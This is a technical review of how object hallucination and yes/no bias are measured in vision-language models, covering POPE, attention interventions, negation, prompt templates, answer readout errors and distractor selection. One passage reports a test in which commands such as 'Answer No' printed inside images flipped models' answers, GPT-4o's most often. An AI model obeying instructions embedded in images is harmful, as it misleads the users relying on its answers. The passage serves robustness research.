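Chan and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are small pieces of text or image, and processes them in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the result, and the weights add up to 100%. Chan and colleagues divided the tokens into three groups: the image, the user's question, and the "system" tokens, which are everything before the image, such as a start marker and standing instructions. Earlier researchers had found that system tokens often get more than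 70% of the attention, although they contain nothing about the picture.

One study compared two hypotheses about why models hallucinate. The image-centric hypothesis, which underlies many existing remedies, is that models hallucinate mainly because they give too little attention to the image. It predicts that moving attention to the image will help, whether it comes from the system tokens or from the question. The system-mediated hypothesis is that models waste attention on system tokens, leaving too little for both the image and the question. It predicts that attention should come from the system tokens, and that moving it to the question will help, as well as moving it to the image.

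The main experiment changed the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, without any retraining. In layers 25 to 32, the researchers

1. added up the attention weights of each group,
2. set the weights of the system tokens to zero, and
3. divided the freed attention between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had.

Shares of 70% for the system tokens, 20% for the image and 10% for the question would become 0%, 66.7% and 33.3%.

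On HallusionBench, where "yes" is the right answer to 42.2% of the questions, the yes-rate fell from 89.8% to 59.6%. Paired accuracy, which requires both answers in a pair to be right, rose from 9.8% to 19.1%. Deleting the system attention without moving it to the other groups left the yes-rate almost unchanged, at 89.3%.

Transfers between single groups gave the clearest comparison of the hypotheses. Moving system attention to the image alone cut the yes-rate to 65.8%, and moving it to the question alone cut it to 39.1%. Moving attention from the question to the image lowered the rate only to 83.4%. The image-centric hypothesis can't easily explain why extra attention to the question had the largest effect. Because the researchers changed the attention directly, the results support the claim that the division of attention in the late layers causally affects how often this model answers "yes".

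### Better vision or a different threshold?

A lower yes-rate does not have to mean that the model sees better. HallusionBench accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%, but a program that always answered "no" would get 57.8%. The published accuracies and yes-rates also make it possible to calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) before and after the intervention:

| Test | Yes-rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
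|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| POPE, adversarial | 57.9% → 45.5% | 82.2% → 85.1% | 1.94 → 2.12 | −0.32 → +0.20 |
| POPE, popular | 52.1% → 42.9% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 2.36 → 2.50 | −0.11 → +0.38 |
| POPE, random | 49.7% → 42.0% | 90.4% → 88.7% | 2.61 → 2.70 | +0.02 → +0.48 |
| MME | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |

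The intervention helped on POPE's adversarial split and hurt on the random split. It hurt even more on MME, the only one of the study's six paired benchmarks on which accuracy fell. Chan and colleagues explain these results by arguing that late attention to system tokens encourages the model to rely on a coarse summary of the image and question. This summary is enough to recognise a landmark, as some MME questions require, or to reject an object chosen at random. It doesn't capture small differences, and when a question depends on them, the model defaults to "yes".

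They offer two pieces of evidence for this account. The excess of "yes" answers was larger on tests that depend on detail, and the intervention made the model's internal representations of image and text less alike (on POPE, their average cosine similarity fell from 0.139 to 0.095). The first is a correlation across tests. The second comes from an intervention, but it doesn't show that coarse representations cause the "yes" answers, because removing a source of information that the image and text tokens share might make them less alike in any case.

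A change of threshold explains much of the pattern more simply. On MME and all three POPE splits, the criterion moved by about 0.5 towards "no", while sensitivity (d′) changed much less. On the adversarial split, the model gave about 230 fewer false yeses and missed about 140 more objects, so accuracy rose. On the random split, it also missed about 140 more objects but gave only about 90 fewer false yeses, because it had given few before the intervention, so accuracy fell. On MME, the model already leaned towards "no", and the intervention pushed it further. The small rise in d′ on POPE may reflect some real improvement in telling present objects from absent ones.

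Two further tests by Chan and colleagues suggest that the effect is largely tied to the word "yes". On NaturalBench's yes/no questions, the intervention raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.0%, but on questions with options A and B, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Song and colleagues similarly found that the lean of text-only models depends on the answer format. In the other test, the researchers asked whether a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries showed a normal scene. The intervention changed the model's answer from "yes" to "no", but the model's explanation described the topping as unusual both times.

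### Do other models behave the same way?

*CAST* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from another attention-based method on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On POPE's popular split, false yeses fell from 274 to 120, but correct yeses also fell, from 1,360 to 1,277. Liu and colleagues' energy-guided decoding (2025) leaves the attention weights unchanged and reads the answer from a layer chosen by a confidence-like score, instead of always using the last layer. This brought yes-rates closer to 50% and improved average accuracy by 4.8%, which suggests that the lean towards one answer depends partly on the model's later layers.

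The attention result does not hold for every model. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Chan and colleagues found a similar drop in the yes-rate on HallusionBench, from 87.2% to 61.5%, but accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, most of the gains disappeared, and the yes-rate rose on three of the five benchmarks tested. Sending system attention only to the image or only to the question still helped this larger model on the two tests they reported, so the imbalance may take a different form in that model.

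For Qwen2-VL-7B, the main intervention never improved accuracy by more than 0.5%. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 69.4% on HallusionBench and fell from 86.6% to 86.4% on MME. Chan and colleagues still see support for their hypothesis, because moving attention from the question to the image did worse on every benchmark. But differences this small are weak evidence about the cause of any lean in Qwen2-VL, especially as the researchers reported only accuracy for it. They suggest, but did not test, that Qwen2-VL may divide its attention more efficiently because its developers trained the image encoder and the language model together.

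All the interventions on vision-language models described here used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't change the attention weights or training data of the strongest commercial models of 2026. They can measure a lean in those models and see how it changes with the prompt, but they can't run the same tests of its cause.

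## How much do the wording of the question and the reading of the answer matter?

Li and colleagues presented POPE as a test whose score hardly depends on how the tester phrases the question. Their evidence came from LLaVA, which scored as follows with four phrasings:

| Question | F1 |
|---|---|
| Is there a [object] in the image? | 68.65 |
| Does the image contain a [object]? | 66.83 |
| Have you noticed a [object] in the image? | 66.67 |
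| Can you see a [object] in the image? | 67.58 |

POPE's F1 score averaged 67.43, with a standard deviation of 0.78. CHAIRi scores ranged from 10.50 to 18.80 across four captioning instructions and averaged 13.88, with a standard deviation of 3.22. Li and colleagues took the smaller spread as confirmation that POPE is more stable.

This proves little, because LLaVA said "yes" to almost everything. Its average F1 was only 0.77 points above the 66.7% it would have scored by always answering "yes", and the spread between phrasings was as large as that gain.

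The two standard deviations are also on different scales, but they can be compared by dividing each by the spread between models. Across the five models in the POPE paper, F1 on the random split had a standard deviation of 8.7 points, and the standard deviation across wordings was about 9% of that. For CHAIRi, the proportion was 77% or 34%, depending on which of the paper's two main caption instructions is used for the comparison. POPE still looks steadier by this measure, but its figure comes from a model whose score could hardly change. InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4, which said "yes" to about 55% of the random questions, would have been a better test.

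### Reliability and validity

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, examined hallucination benchmarks with methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. A reliable test gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what its makers want it to measure. They used two checks of each kind:

- Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two runs of the same test. They ran each benchmark twice on the same models with different random seeds.
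- Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between two equivalent versions of a test.
- Content validity is the share of questions that are clear, correctly labelled and about the right kind of hallucination, according to human reviewers.
- Criterion validity is agreement with a trusted standard. Here the standard was people's judgement of whether the models' responses contradicted the images.

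Every result except content validity is a correlation across models. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

To make the parallel versions, Yan and colleagues reworded caption instructions and free-form questions with synonyms. They negated the yes/no questions, which reverses the right answers. For example, "Is there a chair in the image?" might become "Is there no chair in the image?"

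They tested 20 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from nine open model families, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. The benchmarks were POPE, the yes/no and captioning parts of AMBER, OpenCHAIR (an open-vocabulary version of CHAIR), and two sets of free-form questions, MMHal and GAVIE, whose answers GPT-4o graded. The last row is HQH, their own benchmark of 4,000 free-form questions.

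| Benchmark | Task | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Criterion validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 0.9634 |
| AMBER-d | Yes/no | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 0.9321 |
| AMBER-g | Captions | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 0.6818 |
| MMHal | Free-form | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | Free-form | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 0.7938 |
| HQH | Free-form | 0.9977 | 0.9856 | 0.9556 |

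POPE had the best test-retest reliability and the worst parallel-forms reliability. The first result is unsurprising, since a program that always says "yes" would also get the same score twice. Yan and colleagues blamed the second on answer bias, and gave four models as examples:

| Model | POPE accuracy | POPE yes-rate | Negated accuracy | Negated yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 54.8% | 88.3% | 46.3% | 81.8% |
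| Otter | 66.1% | 75.9% | 46.1% | 80.4% |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 54.8% | 20.2% | 49.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 2.1% |

A constant bias towards one answer can't produce this pattern on its own. For example, a model might say "yes" to 95% of the questions where "yes" is right and to 25% of the others. If it understands negation and its bias doesn't change, those two rates stay the same when the questions are negated, and it scores 85% both times. A model that always says "yes" scores 50% both times. If every model behaved like this, their ranking would be the same on both versions.

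The models must therefore have responded differently to negation. Qwen-VL-7B's scores on the original questions imply that it answered "yes" for about 62% of present objects and 3% of absent ones. If it had handled the negated questions correctly and leaned toward "no" as much as before, it would have answered "yes" to about a third of them, but it answered "yes" to only 2%. Otter and MiniGPT4-Llama2 fell below 50% accuracy. This would happen if they sometimes answered as if the "not" were absent, because the right answer to each original question is the wrong answer to its negated version.

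Other evidence points to trouble with negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 79,000 examples from images, videos and medical data, and found that models often performed at chance level. Negated questions can be awkward for people too, because "No" in reply to "Is there no chair?" could mean that there is no chair or that the questioner is mistaken.

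So POPE's 0.36 reflects both answer bias and poor understanding of negation, while the captioning and free-form benchmarks were tested with an easier change of wording. Captioning still did badly because the new wording changed the length of the captions. When "Describe the image." became "Provide a description of the image.", the average caption from InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL shrank from 105 words to 10, and its CHAIR score fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

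The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 checkpoints. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.10 to 0.69 for POPE's correlation of 0.36 and 0.12 to 0.79 for AMBER-g's 0.53. Many of the checkpoints are closely related, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The data can't show that captioning is more reliable than polling on this measure, though the gap between polling and the free-form benchmarks is harder to attribute to chance.

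The yes/no benchmarks did better on criterion validity. POPE scored 0.96, which means that its automatic scores closely matched people's judgements of the same responses. A close match is expected for a yes/no test because the answers are easy to mark. The match was imperfect partly because some models gave the right answer and then added an explanation that contained a hallucination. The close match doesn't show that POPE scores predict how much a model hallucinates in other tasks. POPE's content validity was lower, at 0.84, mostly because of errors in the MSCOCO labels.

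### Rewording and negation in newer models

Rewording a question without changing its meaning still alters many individual answers. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used a language model to rephrase questions from NaturalBench, then put them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The answer stayed the same under every phrasing for more than 60% of the samples and changed at least once for the rest. In one example, the model answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" Moving the picture two pixels to the left also changed the answer to "no".

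In the butterfly example, the probabilities changed by a large amount, so these cases are not all borderline ones, where the model gives "yes" and "no" nearly equal probability and any small change can switch its answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that the model was much more likely to be correct on questions where its answer was stable.

When a prompt is reworded, benchmark scores can change less than the individual answers do. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice errors in their input, compared three wordings of the prompt on 300 samples. The largest shift was 2.7 points on one of its scores, for Qwen3-VL-235B, and 2.9 points on the other, for Gemini-3-Pro. The ranking of the three models stayed the same. The task is different from POPE's, but the result is good evidence that rewording doesn't always change the scores of large recent models much.

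The two findings are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a new wording changes 150 of a model's 3,000 POPE answers from right to wrong and another 150 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, although one answer in ten has changed. A stable score is enough for ranking models, but not for someone who relies on a single answer.

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions with 11 kinds of change to the text or the images. Some changes kept the right answer, such as shortening "Which animal has longer fur?" to "Which fur is longer?" Others reversed it, for example by adding "not". The models struggled most with changes that reversed the answer, especially negation. The InternVL2 family was the most robust.

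PARC also shows why such comparisons need a correction for guessing. Questions in MMBench, one of its datasets, have 3.7 options on average, and negating a question usually gives it more than one right answer. Before any correction, models looked better on the negated questions than on the originals. Schmalfuss and colleagues rescaled the scores that were at or above chance with the formula

corrected score = (score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score),

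and the order reversed. Negating POPE's questions leaves the chance level at 50%, so accuracy on the two versions is directly comparable.

Researchers have since built larger sets of negated questions. *NegVQA* (2025) has 7,379, which GPT-4o produced by negating existing visual questions and leaving any background information unchanged. *NegT2IBench* (2026) used vision-language models to judge whether a generated picture matched its prompt, including statements about what the picture should not contain. It measured the models' agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With positively worded questions, the best model scored 60.7 on the negated statements, about the same as the agreement between human annotators (59.7). The models scored between 2.3 and 43.5 when the questions were negated.

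*NegT2IBench* also compares a model's probability of "yes" for a question and for its negation. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and the average distance of their sum from 1 shows how far the model is from treating the two questions as opposites. The same check would work on POPE when evaluators can access the probabilities.

### The answer word, the order of options and the rest of the prompt

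A yes/no answer can also depend on the words and layout of the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the model's verdict from the word "yes" or "no" and from the position of that option in the prompt. The paper builds on a 2025 finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that text-only models often give the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", when asked if they approve of an action and when asked if they oppose it.

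*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measured similar biases in text-only models across several languages. With plainly worded questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no", but the size of the lean varied widely. When the question was negative, the measured lean changed direction in 19 of 48 combinations, while the preference for whichever option came second stayed about the same. A correction for a model's yes/no lean may therefore work for only one way of asking. Prompts that offer "yes or no" also fix the order of the options, which could affect the answer.

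The position of the question can matter even more. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) put the text of POPE's questions inside the picture. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.3%, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 84.0% to 55.0% and InstructBLIP's from 74.4% to 54.0%. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP clearly collapsed towards "yes", though the yes-rate of 99% that the paper gives for both doesn't fit their accuracy if the test was balanced. On a balanced test, that yes-rate allows an accuracy of at most 51%, so either the questions were unbalanced or the two figures describe different sets of answers.

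Text in a picture can also act as an instruction. Rosenfeld and colleagues printed short commands such as "Answer No" in red across NaturalBench images. At least one command changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of the images tested, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and, on a larger set of images, 9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA was the weakest of the three models but changed its answers least often, perhaps because it is worse at reading text in pictures.

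Not every change has an effect. Pham and Schott got similar results in *H-POPE* when they asked the questions one after another in a single chat, where earlier wrong answers remained visible, and when they asked each one separately.

Even the text that surrounds the question can matter. Chat models expect their input in a template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B on the first 500 adversarial questions with two templates, one written for LLaVA-1.5 and the model's own:

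| Template | F1 | Precision | Hit rate | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5's | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| The model's own | 86.2% | 95.2% | 78.8% | 41.4% |

With the model's own template, F1 barely changed, but the published rates imply that false yeses fell from 45 to 10. Accuracy rose slightly, from 86.6% to 87.4%, so the two templates rank differently by F1 and by accuracy. Someone who checked only F1 would conclude that the template hardly affects hallucination.

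### From tokens to "yes" and "no"

After the model answers, software classifies the answer as "yes" or "no". This step, called the readout, can change the score even when the model's output stays the same.

At each step, a language model scores every token in its fixed vocabulary, and greedy decoding selects the token with the highest score. LLaVA-1.5-7B's vocabulary has four tokens for "yes" and four for "no", because each word can start with a capital or lowercase letter and can come with or without a space in front.

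An evaluator can search the model's written response for "yes" or "no", or compare the scores of particular tokens at the first generation step. The second method always gives an answer and needs only one generation step, but it depends on comparing the right tokens.

In October 2026, Jayakumar and Thilak showed what happens when a scoring rule compares the wrong tokens. They ran the compressed LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 POPE questions. Its first token was always a capitalised "Yes" (3,893 times) or "No" (5,107 times) with a space in front. They then applied a rule that compares only the tokens for lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space. The model never produced either of these, so the higher-scoring one may not match its actual answer.

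In practice, the two-token rule read every "Yes" correctly but misread many of the answers that were "No". On the adversarial split it turned 924 of 1,644 into "yes":

| | Model said "Yes", read as "yes" | Model said "No", read as "yes" | Model said "No", read as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,174 | 264 | 62 |
| Object absent | 182 | 660 | 658 |

The model's real answers give the F1 of 82.2% and the yes-rate of 45.2% calculated earlier. Under the two-token rule, the true yeses become 1,174 + 264 = 1,438, the false yeses become 182 + 660 = 842, and only 62 missed objects remain. So

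F1 = 2 × 1,438 ÷ (2 × 1,438 + 842 + 62) = 76.1%

yes-rate = (1,438 + 842) ÷ 3,000 = 76.0%.

F1 understates the damage because it favours "yes" answers. It fell by 6.1 points, while accuracy fell by 13.2 points, from 83.1% to 69.9%, and the false-yes rate rose from 12.1% to 56.1%. A model with a mild bias towards "no" would look severely biased towards "yes". F1 fell less on the other splits, by 5.4 points on the popular split and 3.2 on the random split.

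"No" answers were misread as "yes" more often when the object was present. For present objects, the share was about 81% on every split. For absent objects, it was 50% on the adversarial split, 41% on the popular split and 31% on the random split. The scores of the unused tokens therefore seem to carry some information about how close the model was to saying "yes". Jayakumar and Thilak did not save those scores, so they could not measure how much.

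Their fix for this model is to compare the highest score among all four "yes" tokens with the highest among all four "no" tokens. The result matches the model's own answer whenever its first token is one of the eight, except in exact ties. Ties are rare, and a second run of the adversarial split gave the same answer to 2,998 of the 3,000 questions.

### The same readouts on other models

The remedy does not carry over to every model, because token numbers mean different things in different vocabularies. Jayakumar and Thilak tried four readouts on four more models. The first two used the token numbers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the third looked up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary, and the fourth searched the generated text. These are the F1 scores on the adversarial split:

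| Model | Two LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Eight LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.7% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7% | 0.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The first three models use vocabularies from the same family, so the eight borrowed token IDs work for all three. For the last two models, the borrowed IDs correspond to unrelated tokens. As a result, the eight-token rule classifies every answer as "no", which gives an F1 of zero, and the two-token rule classifies nearly every answer as "yes", which gives 66.7%. Most evaluators would recognize an F1 of zero as a sign of a mistake, but they could take 66.7% for the result of a weak or biased model.

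Searching the output text for "yes" or "no" failed only for InstructBLIP. The software took the first match in up to six tokens of output, but the text it received did not begin with the model's answer, so the match came from the wrong place. F1 was exactly 66.7% on all three splits, while reading the answer from the model's own tokens gave 81.8% to 88.2%. The fault was in the evaluation code, so a different program might search InstructBLIP's text correctly.

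Text search can also fail when a model replies without using "yes" or "no", a weakness Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. *ESC* is unusual in describing its solution in detail. Its software first checks whether the response starts with "yes" or "no", then looks for phrases such as "there is no" or "cannot see", then takes the first "yes" or "no" anywhere in the text. If none of these steps finds an answer, it marks the answer as unknown.

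How an evaluator counts unreadable answers also affects the score. Suppose 10% of the responses are unreadable, split evenly between questions about present and absent objects. Counting them all as wrong makes accuracy 5 points lower than counting them all as "no", because "no" is right for the half about absent objects.

### Different baselines for the same model

Papers that propose a way to reduce hallucination usually report the original model's score as a baseline. Jayakumar and Thilak collected the F1 scores that six papers reported for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split. The scores for this one checkpoint spanned 8.5 points, from 73.5% (Tang and colleagues, 2025) to 82.1% (Jana and colleagues, 2026). In five of the six papers, the proposed method improved F1 on this split by less than the 6.1 points that the readout alone can account for.

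The cause of the spread is unknown. None of the six papers states its readout, and Jayakumar and Thilak could not confirm that any of them used the faulty rule. Numerical precision, the prompt and the decoding method could all contribute. For example, Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, got an adversarial F1 of 78.7% from LLaVA-1.5-7B when they sampled its answers according to their probabilities instead of using greedy decoding. If a paper measured its baseline and its method in the same way, the difference between them is still informative, so the spread doesn't show that the proposed methods fail.

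Reported yes-rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B vary as well. These are the results of three papers on the random split with MSCOCO images, with the last four columns calculated from the published figures:

| Source | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-yes rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 39.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| Jayakumar and Thilak | 41.1% | 88.3% | 79.4% | 2.9% | 2.72 | +0.54 |
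| Chan and colleagues | 49.7% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 9.3% | 2.61 | +0.02 |

Sensitivity (d′) is nearly the same in every row, as in the earlier comparison on the adversarial split, and the papers' results differ mainly in the criterion (c). That difference alone raises F1 from 85.5% in the first row to 90.4% in the last.

Several settings differ between these papers. Chan and colleagues put a system message before the image and ended each question with an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". Jayakumar and Thilak used neither, and they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. Like Yin and colleagues, they used greedy decoding, so sampling can't explain the small gap between those two papers' results.

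The added instruction and the system message are the most obvious possible causes of the larger gap. In the template experiment on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, changing the text around the question moved the yes-rate by 13 points, which is more than the 10.5-point gap. But that was a different model, and none of the three papers varies these settings one at a time on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the cause remains uncertain.

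The papers also differ in sample size. Chodavarapu measured an adversarial accuracy of 81.8% for the same model, close to the 82.2% to 83.6% in the other three papers, but used only 444 questions per split. The standard error is nearly 2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### What a paper should report

A POPE score is comparable with another only if readers can check that the two came from the same procedure. For that, a paper needs to state

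- the exact model checkpoint and its numerical precision,
- the full prompt, including the template, any system message and any instruction added to the question,
- the decoding method,
- the readout, with the list of tokens or the text-matching steps, the number of unreadable answers and how they count,
- the image collection, the split and the number of questions, and
- the hit rate and false-yes rate on each split.

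The readout is easy to check in advance. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend running 100 questions with the exact prompt and confirming that the first token of every answer is on the evaluator's list. They prefer a list taken from the model's own vocabulary to one copied from another project.

Researchers who propose a new method should also rerun the original model in the same code, because a baseline copied from another paper may differ from their own rerun by more than the improvement they want to measure. If they claim a result is robust to wording, they should report the hit rate and false-yes rate for each phrasing, since F1 can stay almost constant while both change. Publishing the answer to every question, as Jayakumar and Thilak did, also lets others count how many answers changed.

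## How does the choice of absent objects change the result?

LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answers "yes" for about 3% of the absent objects on POPE's random split and about 12% on the adversarial split. The two splits use the same images and differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. A false-yes rate therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as on the model.

### Common objects and common companions

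Li and colleagues designed the popular and adversarial splits after studying which objects models invented in captions. They hypothesized that models tend to invent objects that are frequent in their training data, and objects that often appear with something in the image. Most of the image instructions used to train the models of 2023 came from MSCOCO, so they ranked its 80 classes by frequency and by how often each appears with a given object.

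They then calculated a hit ratio. For each image, this is the share of the hallucinated objects that belong to the k highest-ranked classes, and the final figure is an average over images. If a caption invents four objects and two of them are among the ten most frequent classes, that image contributes 50% to the top-10 ratio. The ranges below cover mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA, MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4:

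| Ranking of the classes | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency in MSCOCO | 42–55% | 67–75% |
| By co-occurrence with a dining table | 56–66% | 83–91% |
| By co-occurrence with a chair | 52–59% | 82–88% |
| By co-occurrence with a car | 60–76% | 86–97% |
| If all classes were equally likely | about 12.5% | about 37.5% |

The ten most frequent classes made up about half of the hallucinated objects, roughly four times their share of the list. They are probably even more overrepresented than this suggests, because frequent objects are present in more images and so can be hallucinated in fewer.

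The analysis doesn't separate the two hypotheses, because an object that is common overall also appears often with almost any other object. It also doesn't show that the instruction data caused the errors, because objects that are common in MSCOCO are often common in the other images and texts the models learned from.

We also have good reason to expect this pattern. If a small grey shape lies beside a keyboard, "mouse" is usually the right guess. Adversarial sampling keeps only the exceptions, the pictures with a keyboard and no mouse. A model that relies on context will lose points on this split even if context makes it more accurate on ordinary photographs. The split is a fair test of whether a model can reject a plausible object, but it doesn't represent the full range of situations in which plausibility matters.

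Popular sampling is limited in a different way because it covers very few objects. Every image uses the same frequency ranking, so if an image contains three of the 80 classes, its three popular absent objects must come from the six most frequent classes. Poor performance on a single common object can therefore greatly affect the score.

### The three splits compared

In their 2026 audit, Jayakumar and Thilak published the counts for their compressed LLaVA-1.5-7B on each split. There are 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects per split:

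| Split | Hits | False yeses | False-yes rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,191 | 43 | 2.9% | 88.3% | 87.1% |
| Popular | 1,191 | 112 | 7.5% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Adversarial | 1,174 | 182 | 12.1% | 83.1% | 82.2% |

The number of hits is the same on the first two splits, as expected if the "yes" questions are the same. It is 17 lower on the adversarial split, so a few of the "yes" questions there probably differ. InstructBLIP's results from 2023 show a similar drop, from 1,409 hits to 1,400. The drop makes little difference to the comparison. If LLaVA-1.5-7B had also scored 1,191 hits on the adversarial split, its F1 there would have been 82.9%, so false yeses account for 4.2 of the 4.9 points between its random and adversarial scores.

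False "yes" answers more than quadrupled from the random split to the adversarial one, but F1 fell by less than 5 points. Most of this model's errors were missed objects (309 of the 352 on the random split), and their number hardly changed.

The difference between splits used to be much larger. The 2023 figures for InstructBLIP imply false-yes rates of 16.5% on the random split, 31.2% on the popular split and 44.6% on the adversarial split.

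The choice of split can also change the ranking of models. Among the five models in Jayakumar and Thilak's audit, Qwen2-VL-7B had the lowest F1 on the random split (86.7%) but the second highest on the adversarial split (84.6%). Its F1 fell by 2.1 points, compared with 7.1 points for mPLUG-Owl2-7B. Averaging the three splits hides this change in ranking. The average also has no clear meaning as a rate. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average false-yes rate of 7.5% describes an equal mixture of three kinds of question, which there is no reason to expect in practice.

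### From three absent objects to seventy-seven

A false-yes rate of 2.9% sounds low, but the random split has only three absent objects per image. An image with three of MSCOCO's 80 classes lacks the other 77. If someone asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about all of them, the expected number of false yeses would be

77 × 43 ÷ 1,500 = 2.2.

The model would report about two objects that are not there, for every image. This estimate depends on several assumptions:

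- The random questions are representative of all the absent classes. Random sampling makes this reasonable, but 43 errors are a small sample. If the questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.0% to 3.7%, or 1.6 to 2.9 false objects per image.
- Only three of the classes are present. For an image with ten, the estimate falls to 2.0.
- The labels are correct, since a "yes" about an overlooked object is not a hallucination.
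- The answers don't depend on how many other questions the model receives.

The estimate is an average, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Each image could have about two errors, or one image in five could have eleven and the rest none.

Precision changes even more, because it depends on the balance between present and absent objects. If p is the share of questions about present objects, h the hit rate and f the false-yes rate, then

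precision = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

POPE sets p, the share of questions about present objects, to one half, which gives LLaVA-1.5-7B a precision of 96.5% on the random split. With three present and 77 absent objects, p is 3 ÷ 80. At the same hit rate and false-yes rate, the model would on average say yes to 2.4 of the present objects and 2.2 of the absent ones, so its precision would be 52% and its F1 63%.

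Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *THRONE*. They objected that POPE uses only 500 images, covers at most 12 of the 80 classes for each image, and has equal numbers of present and absent objects, although real images lack most classes. Their alternative, POPE-Complete, asks about every class in every image, which comes to 400,000 questions per model for the 5,000 images in MSCOCO's 2017 validation set.

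All 11 models they tested scored lower on the complete version. These are the results for two of them, both with about 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Test | Precision | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | POPE | 81.9% | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | POPE-Complete | 58.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-1.3 | POPE | 58.0% | 98.4% | 73.0% |
| LLaVA-1.3 | POPE-Complete | 7.7% | 99.2% | 14.3% |

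The rough calculation above agrees well with this. If the images contain three of the classes on average, LLaVA-1.5's complete results imply about 1.8 false objects per image.

Kaul and colleagues concluded that POPE severely underestimates hallucination because it samples too few absent classes. They found a similar effect when they limited a score for free descriptions to POPE's choice of classes. They are right about the number of false objects, but 1.8 false objects out of 77 is a false-yes rate of only 2.3%, far below the 12.1% that Jayakumar and Thilak found on the adversarial split. Most absent classes are easy to reject, and precision falls mainly because there are so many of them. POPE can therefore understate the number of false objects in a full search even though its harder splits overstate the error rate for a typical absent class.

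An evaluator who only wants the average can estimate it from the false-yes rate on a large random sample and the formula above, without asking 400,000 questions. The popular and adversarial rates can't replace the random sample's rate, because those splits leave out most of the absent classes. A complete test is still useful for finding which classes cause the errors and whether the errors are concentrated in a few images.

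### Choosing objects for a particular image

POPE's rules for choosing absent objects use statistics about classes and ignore what the picture looks like. Two photographs with the same labelled objects get the same popular and adversarial questions, even if one contains a shape that could easily be mistaken for another object.

Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, looked for more misleading questions. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and compared four ways of choosing what to ask about:

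- Co-occurrence selects absent objects that often appear with the present ones, like POPE's adversarial rule.
- Similarity selects absent objects whose names CLIP places close to the name of a present object. This is a rough substitute for looking alike.
- Image match selects the absent objects that CLIP considers the best match for the particular image.
- False description combines a present object with a wrong detail, such as "red car" for a car of another colour. CLIP again selects the combination that best matches the image.

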